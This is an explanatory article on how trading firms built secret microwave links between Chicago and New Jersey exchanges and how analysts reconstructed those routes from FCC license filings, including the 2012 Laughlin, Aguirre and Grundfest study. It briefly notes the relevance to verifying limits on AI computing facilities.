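# Mapping secret high-frequency trading microwave networks from public license records

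## Why trading firms built private radio links between exchanges

From 2010 on, trading firms and a few specialist telecommunications companies built chains of microwave towers from the suburbs of Chicago to northern New Jersey, and later across Europe. The chains carried market data for high-frequency trading, automated trading in which being microseconds (millionths of a second) faster than rivals decides who profits. Many of the builders used companies with unfamiliar names to hide their involvement, but anyone who transmits on licensed frequencies in the United States must file the details of each link with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC publishes those filings, and outsiders used them to map the secret routes.

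Whether public records can expose a data link its owner wants hidden also matters for artificial intelligence. An agreement limiting the AI computing power at any one facility would be easier to evade if two facilities could share work over an unreported link.

### The price in Aurora and the price in New Jersey

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) runs its trading computers in a data center in Aurora, Illinois, a suburb of Chicago. Its E-Mini futures contract, an agreement made today that settles on a later date, is worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The shares of those companies trade in New Jersey, nearly 1,200 km to the east, as does SPY, a fund that follows the same index.

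News about the overall value of US shares usually moves the price of the E-Mini first and share prices a fraction of a second later. The probable reason, according to *Be grateful for drizzle* in the London Review of Books, is leverage. An E-Mini buyer puts down a modest deposit and then gains or loses as if holding a large block of shares, so traders who think they have useful information tend to trade the E-Mini first.

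For a few milliseconds after the E-Mini rises, the offers to sell SPY in New Jersey are out of date. A program that already has the new E-Mini price from Aurora can buy SPY at the old price. *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest, 2013) estimated what this was worth between April 2010 and August 2012. One step in the E-Mini's price was $12.50 on a contract worth about $65,000. The equivalent for a $130 share of SPY is 2.5 cents, at a time when the gap between SPY's best buying and selling prices could be as small as one cent. About 15% of SPY trades, some 20 billion shares, were extra volume that followed E-Mini price changes. Multiplying 20 billion shares by 2.5 cents gives $0.5 billion. This rough figure is probably too high for SPY, since it assumes a gain of the full 2.5 cents on every share and subtracts no costs,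 but SPY was only one of many securities that follow the E-Mini.

Most of this money goes to whoever arrives first. Angel (2014) writes in *When Finance Meets Physics* that the trader who comes second in a race for a profitable trade loses "whether by one minute, one second, or one nanosecond." Speed also protects market makers, the firms that keep standing offers to buy and sell. They need the news from Aurora to cancel their old prices before someone else trades against them, so even a firm that did not want to race had to pay for a fast link or accept the losses.

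Laughlin and colleagues also calculated the latency (here, the time a signal takes to travel one way across a link) that a trader needed to capture 95% of the SPY profit. Over the 28 months, it fell from 8 milliseconds to 5. No fiber-optic cable between the two places could carry a signal in 5 milliseconds.

### Air against glass

Light covers 299,792 km in a second in a vacuum. Air slows it by about 0.03%, which over the whole distance costs roughly one microsecond. The glass in a fiber-optic cable slows it by about a third. Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues (2020), in *A Bird’s Eye View of the World’s Fastest Networks*, give the length of the geodesic, the shortest path over the Earth's surface, from Aurora to each of three New Jersey data centers. Dividing by the two speeds gives the least time a signal could take:

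| New Jersey data center | What trades there | Geodesic from Aurora | Straight line in air | Straight line in glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carteret | Nasdaq | 1,176 km | 3.92 ms | 5.88 ms |
| Mahwah | New York Stock Exchange | 1,174 km | 3.92 ms | 5.87 ms |
| Secaucus (Equinix NY4) | Cboe's exchanges | 1,186 km | 3.96 ms | 5.93 ms |

Published distances between exchanges differ by more than the margins on which trading firms compete. For Aurora to Carteret, Laughlin and colleagues gave 1,179 km in 2013, while a later version of the same paper, Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2014), gives 1,187 km. With a third published figure included, the range is 11 km, which a radio signal takes 37 microseconds to cover. Latencies from different authors can therefore be compared only to within about a tenth of a millisecond.

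No real cable achieves the times in the last column, because cables have to follow whatever rights of way their owners can get. In early 2010 the fastest fiber let share prices in New Jersey respond 7.25 to 7.95 ms after a change in Chicago. That August Spread Networks opened a more direct cable, at a reported cost of $300 million, and cut the time to 6.65 ms and later 6.55 ms. These times would be slightly longer from Aurora, because they are measured from a building in the city of Chicago, about 60 km closer to New Jersey.

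A Cato Institute review of sociologist Donald MacKenzie's book on the subject gives a time of 5.79 ms for glass fiber. A perfectly straight cable would take about that long, so the figure looks more like a theoretical limit than the speed of a service anyone could buy.

Radio signals travel faster than light in optical fiber, and their path can run nearly straight, over small lakes and other terrain where laying cable is hard. But the equipment at each tower adds a delay as it receives the signal and sends it on. Over 60 km, a signal takes about 100 microseconds less through air than through fiber, so a radio that adds that much delay cancels the speed advantage. Most microwave radios on sale in 2010 added tens to thousands of microseconds because they were designed for reliability and data volume. Laughlin and colleagues estimate that within two years at least thirteen manufacturers had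 developed equipment for the low-latency market. Some advertised delays under 10 microseconds.

The 2014 version calculates the latency of one good route. Light takes 3.96 ms to travel the geodesic, the route's extra 9 km adds 0.03 ms, and twenty radios at an assumed 7 microseconds each add 0.14 ms. The total of 4.13 ms is about 2.4 ms faster than the best cable. By 2016, according to the Cato Institute's review, microwave links had reached 3.98 ms.

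A typical radio channel carried between 140 and 190 megabits per second, far less than the terabits a fiber cable can carry. This hardly mattered for trading. The E-Mini's price changed about 10,000 times a day, and sending "up" or "down" takes a couple of bits, so the essential signal averaged about one bit per second. Weather was a bigger problem, because rain weakens the signal and gales push dishes out of line. People in the business told the London Review of Books that a good link still works more than 99% of the time.

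### How far apart the towers can stand

Microwaves at these frequencies travel in a nearly straight line and the Earth curves away beneath them, so a long route needs many hops, each a single radio link between two towers. Two clearances determine how high the antennas must be.

The first is the bulge of the Earth. Between two towers on flat ground, the surface rises above a straight line drawn from base to base, and it rises most at the midpoint. For a hop of *D* kilometers the height of the bulge in meters is approximately

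bulge ≈ *D*² / (50 × *K*)

The factor *K* corrects for the atmosphere. Air thins with height, which bends the beam slightly downward. This has the same effect as making the Earth's radius *K* times larger. A typical value is 4/3.

The beam also needs room around it. A radio wave spreads out between the antennas, and an obstacle close to the direct line can reflect or block enough of it to weaken the signal at the far end. Engineers keep a region called the Fresnel zone clear. At the midpoint, for a frequency of *f* gigahertz, its radius in meters is approximately

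Fresnel clearance ≈ 8.7 × √(*D* / *f*)

On a 60 km hop at 6 GHz, one of the bands that US rules leave open to private networks, the Earth's bulge is 3,600 / (50 × 4/3), or 54 m, and the Fresnel clearance is 8.7 × √10, or about 28 m. With another 10 m for trees and buildings, the antennas at both ends must sit about 90 m above the ground. The bulge grows with the square of the distance, so a 100 km hop would need antennas nearly 200 m up.

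Laughlin and colleagues put the practical limit on the distance between towers at about 70 km for antennas no higher than 100 m. Their own formulas, with the values used here, give closer to 64 km, though placing towers on hills can easily make up the difference. At either spacing, a route of some 1,180 km over mostly ordinary terrain needs about twenty hops, and the better-planned routes have roughly that many. Others have far more. Bhattacherjee and colleagues found that the networks connecting Aurora with Secaucus in 2020 had between 22 and 74 towers each. AT&T had already linked New York and Chicago by microwave in 1949, using 34 hops to carry telephone calls and television.

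### Why secrecy paid

A microwave route was cheap to copy. Each hop cost between $100,000 and $250,000 to install, so a twenty-hop route cost at most $5 million, a sixtieth of the reported price of Spread Networks' cable. Laughlin and colleagues guessed that a builder in a hurry could finish within 6 to 12 months of starting the licensing process. They found that the first clandestine route was fully licensed in autumn 2010, which would put it on the air in early 2011, when everyone else was still paying for fiber and was about two milliseconds behind. Neither money nor technology would have held back a determined rival for much more than a year. Secrecy protected the lead, and the longer rivals did not know about the route, the longer its operator could keep winning trades.

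MacKenzie (2019), in *Just how fast?*, counted 17 rival microwave links built since 2010 between CME's data center and New Jersey. Only three firms were still competing when he wrote.

Firms planning a route also had to compete for tower space and radio frequencies. A tower has room for a limited number of dishes, and two links on the same frequency interfere if their beams come too close. Private networks in the US mostly had to use 30 or 40 MHz channels in two bands, around 6 GHz and 11 GHz, because rain disrupts higher frequencies too much and lower ones rarely offer a wide enough channel free of interference. A firm that revealed its route before securing the towers and licenses would have shown its rivals which sites to rent.

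The scarcity of tower sites depended on the year and on how close the race was. In 2012 the trading networks used around 490 of the roughly 19,000 towers in the strip between Chicago and New Jersey. A route that bows steadily away from the geodesic (the shortest path), until it is 70 km off at the midpoint, adds less than 10 km to the distance. But a signal takes 33 microseconds to travel 10 km, and as the leaders converged, the margin between them shrank to one microsecond or less. One microsecond is 300 m of path, which lets a route stray only about 13 km at its midpoint, even with no zigzags. That narrow belt filled up. In 2014 insiders told the London Review of Books that putting new dishes along the geodesic was close to impossible because others had already rented all the space on the nearest towers. They overstated the difficulty somewhat, since a newcomer completed the second-shortest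 route between Aurora and Secaucus in 2020.

Competition was most intense at the ends of the routes. For years CME did not allow the competing firms to put dishes on the roof of its data center in Aurora, so their signals crossed the last few hundred meters by fiber, which added perhaps a microsecond. To shorten that stretch, a company affiliated with Jump Trading, a large high-frequency trading firm, paid $14 million for a field across the road, nearly three times the cost of a complete twenty-hop route. MacKenzie reports that the other two competitors then had to build close to the data center as well.

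### Builders and carriers

Jump was building a network for its own use. A private network serves the firm that pays for it, sometimes along with a few partners. Its owner has no customers to attract, so it gains nothing by publishing a map of the network or its latency.

Carriers build the same towers and rent out the capacity. The best-known is McKay Brothers, of Oakland, California, which has sold microwave bandwidth since 2012, according to its product page, *Low Latency Private Bandwidth and Global Reach*. A magazine article carried by Magzter describes both kinds of builder in Aurora, where Jump had a plot, the trading firm DRW had fixed an antenna to a light pole, and McKay had a pole next to it. Exchanges also became carriers. *NYC-Chicago Microwave Link Nears Turn-On* (Flanagan, 2013) reported that in May 2013 CME and Nasdaq were about to open a joint microwave service between Aurora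 and Carteret that would take 36% less time than competing fiber. Compared with Spread Networks' 6.55 ms, that would be about 4.2 ms.

One seller of such circuits, posting to a network engineers' mailing list in NANOG's *60 ms cross-continent* (2020), quoted rents of $20,000 to $185,000 a month for 10 megabits per second between CME and Secaucus. If this one person's claim is even roughly right, a year's rent at the top price would pay for nearly half of a new route.

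Carriers advertise, so their networks are much easier to follow than private ones. It is difficult to tell which firms use a carrier's route, though, because one chain of towers may carry traffic for many trading firms and license filings do not list the customers.

In 2026 the trade is still active and the endpoints are the same. In February McKay Brothers (2026) announced faster connections between Ontario and the exchanges in Mahwah, Secaucus and Carteret, and stressed that every client can buy every tier of service. In March the company added a service from Aurora to Sydney with a round trip that is, by its own figures, under 168 ms (McKay Brothers, 2026). Avelacom, a competitor, claimed 170.85 ms in November for a new fiber route to Sydney, according to Telecompaper's *Avelacom launches fibre route between Sydney and CME data centre in Illinois*.

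The carriers have also begun to build routes to cloud computing sites. In October, McKay Brothers (2026) introduced wireless routes from Aurora and New Jersey to Amazon's cloud hubs in Columbus, Ohio, and Ashburn, Virginia, with a latency under 2 ms from Aurora to Columbus and under 4 ms from Aurora to Ashburn. CME may also move its trading platform to the cloud. Bulusu (2026) reported in *CME achieves ultra-low latency in Globex cloud migration test* that the exchange had finished initial performance tests there. The site that hosts the cloud version will become the western endpoint for the competing networks, and even a move of a few kilometers would change the value of every tower site near the present data center.

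## What a microwave license file discloses and what it conceals

Microwave dishes send out narrow beams, so many links can use one channel in the same region, but only if somebody checks each new link for interference with its neighbors. The check requires the exact position of both ends, the frequency and the power, so regulators license fixed microwave one site at a time. These data are also enough to draw the link on a map.

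### From coordination to cancellation

In the United States, Part 101 of the FCC's rules sets out the procedure. It dates from 1996, when private operators and common carriers (companies that sell service to the public) had begun to share the same bands. According to an FCC order from that year, the two groups had joined to develop common interference standards and coordination procedures. The September 2026 version of *47 CFR Part 101* still has sections on coordination, conditional operation, construction deadlines, termination and license periods.

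*47 C.F.R. Subpart B* requires an applicant to coordinate its frequencies with existing users in the area and earlier applicants before filing. Rival networks on the same corridor could therefore learn of a planned link before the FCC did, and others sometimes learned of it too. Laughlin and colleagues combined coordination notices with license data and industry sources, and estimated that around 20 entities were building or running microwave links between Chicago and New Jersey in 2012.

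The application then goes into the Universal Licensing System (ULS), the FCC's public database of wireless licenses, where anyone can read it while it is pending. A common carrier has to wait while the FCC gives public notice and allows time for objections. The FCC's *Accepted for Filing* (2025), a December 10 notice, lists many T-Mobile links at this stage, with coordinates and frequencies. The FCC also used to hold applications for private links until 30 days after a public notice, but the Telecommunications Act of 1996 removed that requirement (Federal Register, 1996). Bhattacherjee and colleagues searched for the trading networks in a private category, the Microwave Industrial/Business Pool, so notices like *Accepted for Filing* are a poor place to look for them.

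A link can go on the air before the FCC grants its license. The Software Defined Radio Forum's *Incumbent Fixed Service Data in the U.S. U-NII 5 & 7 Bands* (2021), an industry report on the quality of ULS data, quotes a 2020 FCC order on this point. The main conditions are that coordination has succeeded and the application is pending in the ULS. Dating a route by its license grants may therefore give too late a date. Laughlin and colleagues counted applications as well as granted licenses.

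According to the same order, an operator with a blanket authorization for temporary links may run one at a fixed place for up to a year without asking the FCC about the location or reporting the technical details. It has to register the link only if it wants protection from new unlicensed equipment, such as Wi-Fi access points, in the same band. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary and conditional authorizations* (2012) was stricter about temporary stations that served subscribers. An operator who meant to keep one in place for more than six months had to apply for a license there. A trading firm could in principle have bridged a missing hop with a temporary link that never appeared in the ULS. A whole route of temporary links seems much less likely, given what the towers cost and how long the firms meant to use them.

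After the grant, the licensee has a limited time to build the link and must certify that it has finished. The license runs for ten years. Radyn, a company that manages wireless licenses for clients, republishes FCC files on its website. Its *Overview for Microwave License WQXS771*, for New Line Networks, a licensee on the Chicago–New Jersey corridor, gives the license's dates as May 31, 2016 and May 31, 2026.

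Some licenses end early. The FCC publishes lists of licenses it is about to terminate, and New Line Networks had one license on a list with an April 2019 termination date and two on another with dates in May. A termination may mean that nobody ever built the link, so these lists are a useful check on a map drawn from licenses alone. Licenses also stay visible after they end. Radyn's *Overview for Microwave License WRAI996* lists one New Line Networks license as "Terminated", and its *Overview for Microwave License WQWE641* lists another as "Expired". Old entries like these make it possible to reconstruct what a network looked like in an earlier year.

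### The fields of a file

One license covers one transmitting site and all the links that leave it. A two-way hop therefore normally appears in two files, one for each end.

The examples below come from two licenses. The ownership details and dates are from Radyn's *Overview for Microwave License WQXM543*, which covers a New Line Networks site. The technical entries are from the license for a short link in Illinois, which the Software Defined Radio Forum printed as a sample.

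| Field | Example | Use to an outside analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Call sign | WQXM543 | Identifies the license |
| Registration number | 0024256844 | Groups the licenses of one filer |
| Licensee | New Line Networks LLC | Gives the legal holder |
| Contact | Chicago office suite, telephone number, e-mail address | May point to a parent company |
| Grant and expiration | April 14, 2016; April 14, 2026 | Dates the link |
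| Transmitter position | 39°27′00.0″ N, 90°37′26.0″ W | Places one end of the hop |
| Receiver position | 39°17′46.0″ N, 90°39′40.5″ W | Places the other end |
| Antenna heights | 47.2 m and 54.9 m | Shows where on each tower the dish hangs |
| Frequency | 10,755 MHz | Indicates the likely effect of rain |
| Radio | Ceragon FibeAir IP-20C | Allows a guess at the delay per tower |
| Maximum data rate | 530 megabits per second | Limits what the link can carry |

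Any estimate of a radio's delay from a license file is weak, because latency figures for these radios are generally confidential, as Laughlin and colleagues note. The files also have no fields for a link's purpose, the firms whose data it carries, or the next hop in the network. An analyst has to work out how the hops connect from their positions.

The ULS spreads each license over several tables. To draw a hop, an analyst starts with the path table, which pairs a numbered transmitting location with a numbered receiving location. The location table gives the coordinates of both locations, and the call sign links the rows in the two tables. The database has more than 80 tables, none with a header row, so anyone writing a program to read them needs the FCC's separate documentation to identify the columns.

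Anyone can search the ULS through a web page. For larger jobs, the FCC has posted complete files of all microwave licenses every week and a file of changes every day, free of charge. Pending applications are in separate files with a different structure, so a program that downloads only the licenses will miss links already operating under a pending application. The Forum's report describes the service as somewhat unreliable. The FCC moved the files in March 2020 without notice and left old copies at the previous address for months, so an automated program could have kept reading outdated data.

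The records remained public through 2025 and into 2026. Besides the notice of December 2025, the FCC published lists of licenses due to terminate in July 2026. In August 2026 Radyn's *Microwave License Search* still offered searches by licensee, frequency, or distance from a point. This is good evidence that outsiders could still look up individual links, though it does not establish that the complete weekly files appeared without a break. The FCC has its own reason to keep posting them. In 2020 it opened part of the 6 GHz band to new unlicensed devices, and the automated systems that keep those devices from interfering with microwave links have to download the ULS every day.

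### Two hops out of Mahwah

License files for links out of Mahwah, where the New York Stock Exchange has its data center, show how one license can be matched to the next. According to Radyn, one license lists a transmitter at "Mahwah-dc" and a receiver at "Ringwood North". Another covers the transmitters at Ringwood North, and Radyn shows one link from there back to Mahwah-dc and another onward to "Sparta".

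| Site | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Mahwah-dc | 41°04′44.1″ N | 74°08′59.1″ W |
| Ringwood North | 41°03′25.3″ N | 74°14′58.5″ W |
| Sparta | 41°00′35.6″ N | 74°35′37.4″ W |

Over distances this short the Earth is nearly flat, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the length of a hop. One arcsecond (a 3,600th of a degree) of latitude is about 30.85 m. An arcsecond of longitude shrinks toward the poles and is about 23.35 m at Mahwah. Ringwood North lies 78.8 arcseconds south of Mahwah-dc and 359.4 arcseconds west of it:

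south: 78.8 × 30.85 m ≈ 2.43 km

west: 359.4 × 23.35 m ≈ 8.39 km

length: √(2.43² + 8.39²) ≈ 8.74 km

The two licenses give identical coordinates for Ringwood North, to a tenth of an arcsecond, so the chain continues from there. The same calculation gives 29.4 km for the hop to Sparta. The frequencies fit these lengths. The short hop uses channels near 18 GHz, where rain weakens the signal more, and the long one uses a channel near 11 GHz.

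Together the two hops measure about 38.15 km, and the geodesic from Mahwah-dc to Sparta is about 38.11 km. The route is therefore only about 40 m longer than the geodesic, and this excess distance delays a signal by roughly an eighth of a microsecond.

The chain is nearly straight, but two hops are too few to show where it leads. The geodesic from Mahwah to Aurora starts about 9 degrees north of west, while these hops run 16 and 10 degrees south of west. They may lead to a trunk route that also serves the other New Jersey data centers. New Line Networks has a license for a link between Pen Argyl, Pennsylvania, and a site it also calls Sparta, which would fit such a route. But licensees choose their own site names. Radyn's *Locations for Microwave License WQWL989* lists a receiver on a different tower, about 3 km from the Sparta in the table, and either tower could plausibly be called "Sparta".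 An analyst would have to compare coordinates before adding the Pen Argyl link to the chain.

Different names can also refer to the same site. License WQWL989 lists a receiver at "CRF1700", 30 m from Mahwah-dc. A third licensing file, from Radyn, lists a transmitter at "MAP", 2 m from Mahwah-dc. All three names almost certainly refer to the same place.

Coordinates rarely agree as closely as they do at Ringwood North. WQWL989 and the license in Radyn's *Locations for Microwave License WQVA538* both list a tower at 25 Mountain Road in Mahwah, but their positions for it differ by about 8 m. A program that looked for identical coordinates would treat it as two towers. The FCC's rules allow an error of one arcsecond in each direction, so two correct filings for one tower could put it nearly 80 m apart. A program therefore has to accept near matches, but if it accepts too wide a gap it will merge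 separate towers. License WQVA538 lists two receivers with different names only 17 m apart, at the same ground elevation. They could be a single tower that the licensee entered twice, or two neighboring towers. The difference hardly matters for measuring a route, but it would matter to anyone trying to work out which networks share a tower.

### Errors in the database

Licensees are responsible for their own entries, and the ULS does little to catch mistakes. The Software Defined Radio Forum found a license that listed a 500 MHz channel instead of a 5 MHz one, and antenna entries that gave the model of a radio. The model of the main receiving antenna was missing from 6,261 records, or 7%, while only 118 heights were missing.

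These problems worried the Forum because it wanted to calculate interference, which depends heavily on antennas and receivers, whereas route mapping depends on positions and dates. The report gives no error rate for tower coordinates. Large errors would at least be noticeable, because a mistake of one minute of latitude would shift a tower's recorded position by almost 2 km, and the hop would no longer meet its neighbor.

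A more serious problem for mapping is what the Forum calls a "zombie path", an entry for a link that no longer exists. Suppose a company closes a two-way hop between towers A and B. It can delete the whole license at A for free. But if the license at B also covers other links, removing the one to A counts as a modification, and the FCC charges a fee. Some licensees leave the entry alone, so the ULS still shows a link from B to A. The Forum found about 1,200 such paths by comparing the ULS with a private database belonging to Comsearch, a company that coordinates frequencies for applicants. Judging by the Forum's other totals, that is probably around 1% of the paths it examined.

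An analyst can't tell a zombie path from a genuine one-way link using the ULS alone, but can flag every hop licensed in only one direction. Such a hop is suspicious if all the other hops on the route run both ways.

Even a correct, current license does not prove that a link is working, as Laughlin and colleagues note about their own maps. Bhattacherjee and colleagues assumed that an active license on a complete route means a working link, because towers are difficult and expensive to rent and a firm must choose its towers before it can file. This assumption is reasonable for a complete route but much less safe for an isolated hop or a route still missing a few towers.

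### Shell licensees

Laughlin and colleagues found that the licensee was generally a company created to separate the route from whoever used or operated it, although some licensees were carriers that did business openly. A shell licensee keeps the user's name off the license without a false entry, because the shell is the legal holder. The licensees' names also revealed little about the users. For example, networks that had only some of their licenses in 2012 included China Cat Productions and Pitt Power LLC.

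One operator divided its route among three licensees: Thought Transmissions, Fundamental Broadcasting and Comprehensive Wireless. A search for any one of these names would have returned a broken chain of towers with no obvious purpose. Someone who searched by location could still find the whole route, because the hops met at the same towers.

Networks hid their owners more successfully than their routes. In 2020 Bhattacherjee and colleagues could find little online about Jefferson Microwave, Pierce Broadband and Webline Holdings, although all three had fast, complete networks. The researchers found hints of connections with well-known network providers in license details and press reports. These hints were missing for some networks and hard to verify for others, so they used only the names in the FCC's files. They suggested licensees' e-mail addresses as a lead for later work.

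In the New Line Networks files, the registration number is the most dependable lead. It is the same on all five of the company's licenses mentioned here or in Radyn's *Overview for Microwave License WQYB430*, even though the company's name appears in three slightly different forms. The number therefore shows which licenses belong to one filer, but it does not help connect two shell companies, because each can register separately.

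One license lists an e-mail address at newlinenet.com, as expected, but the others list a legal department's address at wcwtech.com. Those initials fit World Class Wireless, which had its own Chicago–New Jersey route in 2012. This is a guess from three letters, and it would need support from the domain's registration or company records. Even if it is right, a shared legal department could mean one owner, a joint venture, or a contract for administrative services.

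Two licensees that share an office suite and telephone number are probably connected, but the suite may belong to a law firm or an agent that files for many clients. A named contact person, as on license WQYB430, can be more useful if court records or a professional profile show who employs that person. No trading firm is named in the licensee or contact entries for New Line Networks.

Shared towers are weak evidence of shared ownership. Tower companies rent space to competitors, and three of the Mahwah licenses use the same tower on Mountain Road or point a link at it. It is much better evidence when one licensee's chain stops at a tower where another's begins and neither makes a complete route alone. The two then probably belong to the same network. Bhattacherjee and colleagues proposed searching for such pairs, but warned that the results would be uncertain. Matching radio models and filing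 dates where the chains meet would strengthen the case.

The most direct evidence would be a later transfer. Part 101 has a section on applications to transfer or assign a license, and these applications must identify both the old and new holders. This would nearly prove who took over a network, though the new holder could be another shell. Neither Laughlin and colleagues nor Bhattacherjee and colleagues describe using transfer records to identify an owner.

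## The 2012 reconstruction of fifteen routes and its check against trading timestamps

In 2012 Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest collected the license filings for the whole corridor between Chicago and New Jersey and used them to reconstruct routes. As an independent check, they used exchange data to measure how long share prices in New Jersey took to react to trades in Chicago. If firms were using the routes, that reaction time should have fallen as the routes came into service.

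Laughlin and colleagues circulated a draft of the study in November 2012 that already had the main results, and the February 2013 version closely follows it. A January 2014 manuscript moves the table of routes to an appendix, adds a check on the exchanges' clocks, and connects one licensee to the firm behind it. The final article came out in the *Financial Review* in April 2014.

### Fifteen complete routes

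Laughlin and colleagues wrote software that searched the FCC's license database for unbroken chains of hops between the Chicago area and the New Jersey data centers. Their cutoff for both grants and applications was September 1, 2012. They found 15 complete routes with a total of 554 hops, including the one that its operator had divided among three licensees. In the 2014 version, they say that some of the 15 had only a complete set of applications at that date.

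The reconstruction used the shortest path where a route forked or ended at several data centers. The software treated two sets of coordinates as one tower if they were close enough, but the paper does not give the cutoff, so an outsider could not repeat the matching exactly.

For each route they calculated the excess latency. This is the delay on top of the time light needs to cover the geodesic between the route's two ends:

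excess latency = *N* × *L* + *E* / *c*

*N* is the number of hops, *L* the delay each radio adds, *E* the excess distance and *c* the speed of light, about 0.3 km per microsecond. The license files supply *N*, *E* and the radio's model, but not *L*, so the researchers assumed 10 microseconds per hop on every route.

Jefferson Microwave's route had 20 hops and was 9 km longer than its geodesic:

radios: 20 × 10 = 200 microseconds

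extra distance: 9 / 0.3 = 30 microseconds

Light takes 3.96 ms to cover the geodesic of 1,187 km. Adding the 230 microseconds of excess latency gives about 4.19 ms. SW Networks, at the other extreme, needed 77 hops and strayed so much that its route was 150 km too long:

radios: 77 × 10 = 770 microseconds

extra distance: 150 / 0.3 = 500 microseconds

Its geodesic was almost the same length, 1,190 km, and the total comes to about 5.24 ms. Even this route was more than a millisecond faster than the best fiber, which took 6.55 ms.

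The full set, in order of excess latency, looks like this:

| Licensee | Files | First filing | Hops | Geodesic (km) | Excess distance (km) | Excess latency (microseconds) | Megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson Microwave | 91 | Aug 17, 2011 | 20 | 1,187 | 9 | 230 | 2 × 165 |
| Zen Networks | 117 | Nov 22, 2011 | 31 | 1,179 | 9 | 340 | 2 × 191 |
| Webline Holdings | 89 | Sep 29, 2011 | 32 | 1,186 | 14 | 367 | 191 |
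| High Voltage Communications | 134 | Feb 28, 2012 | 25 | 1,179 | 53 | 427 | 2 × 167 |
| World Class Wireless | 386 | Oct 7, 2011 | 30 | 1,184 | 60 | 500 | 167 |
| Coralinks | 91 | Nov 15, 2011 | 33 | 1,180 | 56 | 518 | 139 |
| Auburn Data Systems | 98 | Dec 11, 2010 | 40 | 1,186 | 38 | 527 | 164 |
| Appalachian Broadcasting | 63 | Jun 28, 2011 | 26 | 1,128 | 83 | 539 | 2 × 191 |
| MVC Research | 38 | Mar 23, 2012 | 36 | 1,165 | 59 | 557 | 167 |
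| TRF Services | 77 | Mar 7, 2012 | 31 | 1,179 | 76 | 563 | 167 |
| AB Services | 43 | Sep 22, 2010 | 18 | 1,140 | 129 | 610 | 2 × 155 |
| Newgig Networks | 73 | Oct 5, 2011 | 37 | 1,135 | 75 | 620 | 2 × 139 |
| Velox Networks | 44 | Mar 30, 2012 | 37 | 1,155 | 92 | 677 | 139 |
| Thought Transmissions | 213 | Dec 23, 2010 | 81 | 1,104 | 122 | 1,216 | 135 |
| SW Networks | 219 | Aug 2, 2011 | 77 | 1,190 | 150 | 1,270 | 139 |

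The number of files is a poor guide to the size of a network. MVC Research filed 38 for its 36 hops, about one per tower, while Jefferson filed 91 for 20 hops. Revisions add files, and the 386 from World Class Wireless include applications for other routes, such as one from Chicago to Washington, DC. The published table also has a few small errors. For example, the excess distance for World Class Wireless is 3 km more than the difference between the two lengths used to calculate it. Correcting these errors would not change the order of the networks.

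The geodesics differ by up to 86 km because the routes do not all start and end in the same places. Thought Transmissions' towers span only 1,104 km, so some other link, probably fiber, had to carry the signal the rest of the way to the data centers. The formula omits that link and the cable between the dishes and radios at each tower, which averages about 150 m per tower and would add 15 to 60 microseconds over a whole route. The estimates are therefore somewhat too low for any given radio delay, especially for routes whose towers stop short of the data centers.

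The radio delay is the least certain number in the calculation. A digital radio must collect a block of data before it can correct errors in it or pass it on. At 165 megabits per second, storing 64 bytes and reading them out again takes about 6 microseconds by the researchers' formula, and doing the same with a full packet of 1,024 bytes takes about 100. They considered 1 to 20 microseconds per hop realistic on these routes. The choice greatly affects the rankings in the middle of the table. Auburn Data Systems, with a fairly direct route but 40 hops, would come fourth if every radio added 1 microsecond and eleventh if every radio added 20.

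If every firm had used the same radio, Jefferson would come first throughout that range, because no other route combined so few hops with so little extra distance. But the firms used different radios. Zen Networks had the same excess distance as Jefferson and 31 hops to Jefferson's 20, so radios with about a third less delay than Jefferson's would have given it lower excess latency. License files are enough to distinguish a good route from a bad one, but not to determine reliably which of two good routes is faster.

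### How much better the routes could have been

The excess latency of the fifteen routes varied more than fivefold under the same assumption about radios. Laughlin and colleagues attributed this variation to how well the builders had planned each route.

Extra distance comes mainly from changes of direction. If a route turns by an angle *α* (in radians) at every tower, alternately left and right, it exceeds the straight line by roughly the fraction *α*²/8. Turns of 10 degrees add about 4.5 km between Aurora and New Jersey, and turns of 20 degrees add four times as much. Jefferson's extra 9 km corresponds to turns of about 14 degrees at every tower, and SW Networks' extra 150 km to turns of about 55 degrees.

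An engineer who plans one hop at a time picks the reachable tower closest to the right direction, then repeats this from there. Laughlin and colleagues inferred from the density of towers that only five to ten are reachable at each step. With so few choices, this method produces an excess length of roughly 30 to 120 km, about what most of the fifteen routes show. An engineer who plans several hops together can accept a slightly worse first tower if it lines up well with the second.

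They tested this by computer, searching for the fastest path over existing towers. With the top of every tower available, the best route was only 0.2 km longer than the geodesic. Because full availability is unrealistic, they asked tower companies about a sample of sites and modeled how likely a tower, and a given height on it, was to be free. The program still found 7,700 routes, which they describe as shorter than any of the fifteen. Typical examples had 19 to 24 hops and an excess distance of 4 to 10 km. This distance range slightly overlaps with Jefferson and Zen, so "shorter than any" cannot be exactly right. The model did not include competition for frequencies, which they expected to become a serious constraint on new routes.

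On this basis they predicted that better planning and faster radios would cut the latency to about 4.03 ms, roughly 0.1 ms above the limit. In March 2014 McKay Brothers (2014) announced a round trip of 8.12 ms between Aurora and Carteret, or 4.06 ms each way, which was close to the prediction. By 2016 links had latencies below the predicted figure.

### Filings, capacity and cost

In the two years to September 2012, companies applied for about 94,000 microwave paths in the United States with a total length of 1.3 million km, counting each direction and each frequency separately. At least 1,422 of these paths, totaling 51,606 km, appeared to belong to trading networks between Chicago and New Jersey. Laughlin and colleagues' figures put these networks at 4% of the length and 1.5% of the paths, although the paper describes the fifteen routes as about a twentieth of all the microwave mileage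 licensed.

The average trading path was about 36 km long, against 14 km for all applications, so an analyst who knew none of the licensees' names could look for long hops that line up. When the researchers drew all the applications on one map, a triangle joining Chicago, New York and Washington was plainly visible.

The license files also give the maximum data rate of each channel, which was between 135 and 191 megabits per second. Six of the fifteen routes had two channels. Laughlin and colleagues added up these maximum rates and got a total of about 3.4 gigabits per second for all fifteen routes. Radios may run more slowly in bad weather, which would lower the total.

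For the cost they had no invoices, only industry rules of thumb. They took the top of the usual price range, $250,000 per hop, because trading firms wanted custom equipment. The calculation runs as follows:

construction: 554 hops × $250,000 ≈ $139 million

tower rent: 554 hops × two 8-foot antennas × $100 per foot per month ≈ $10.6 million a year

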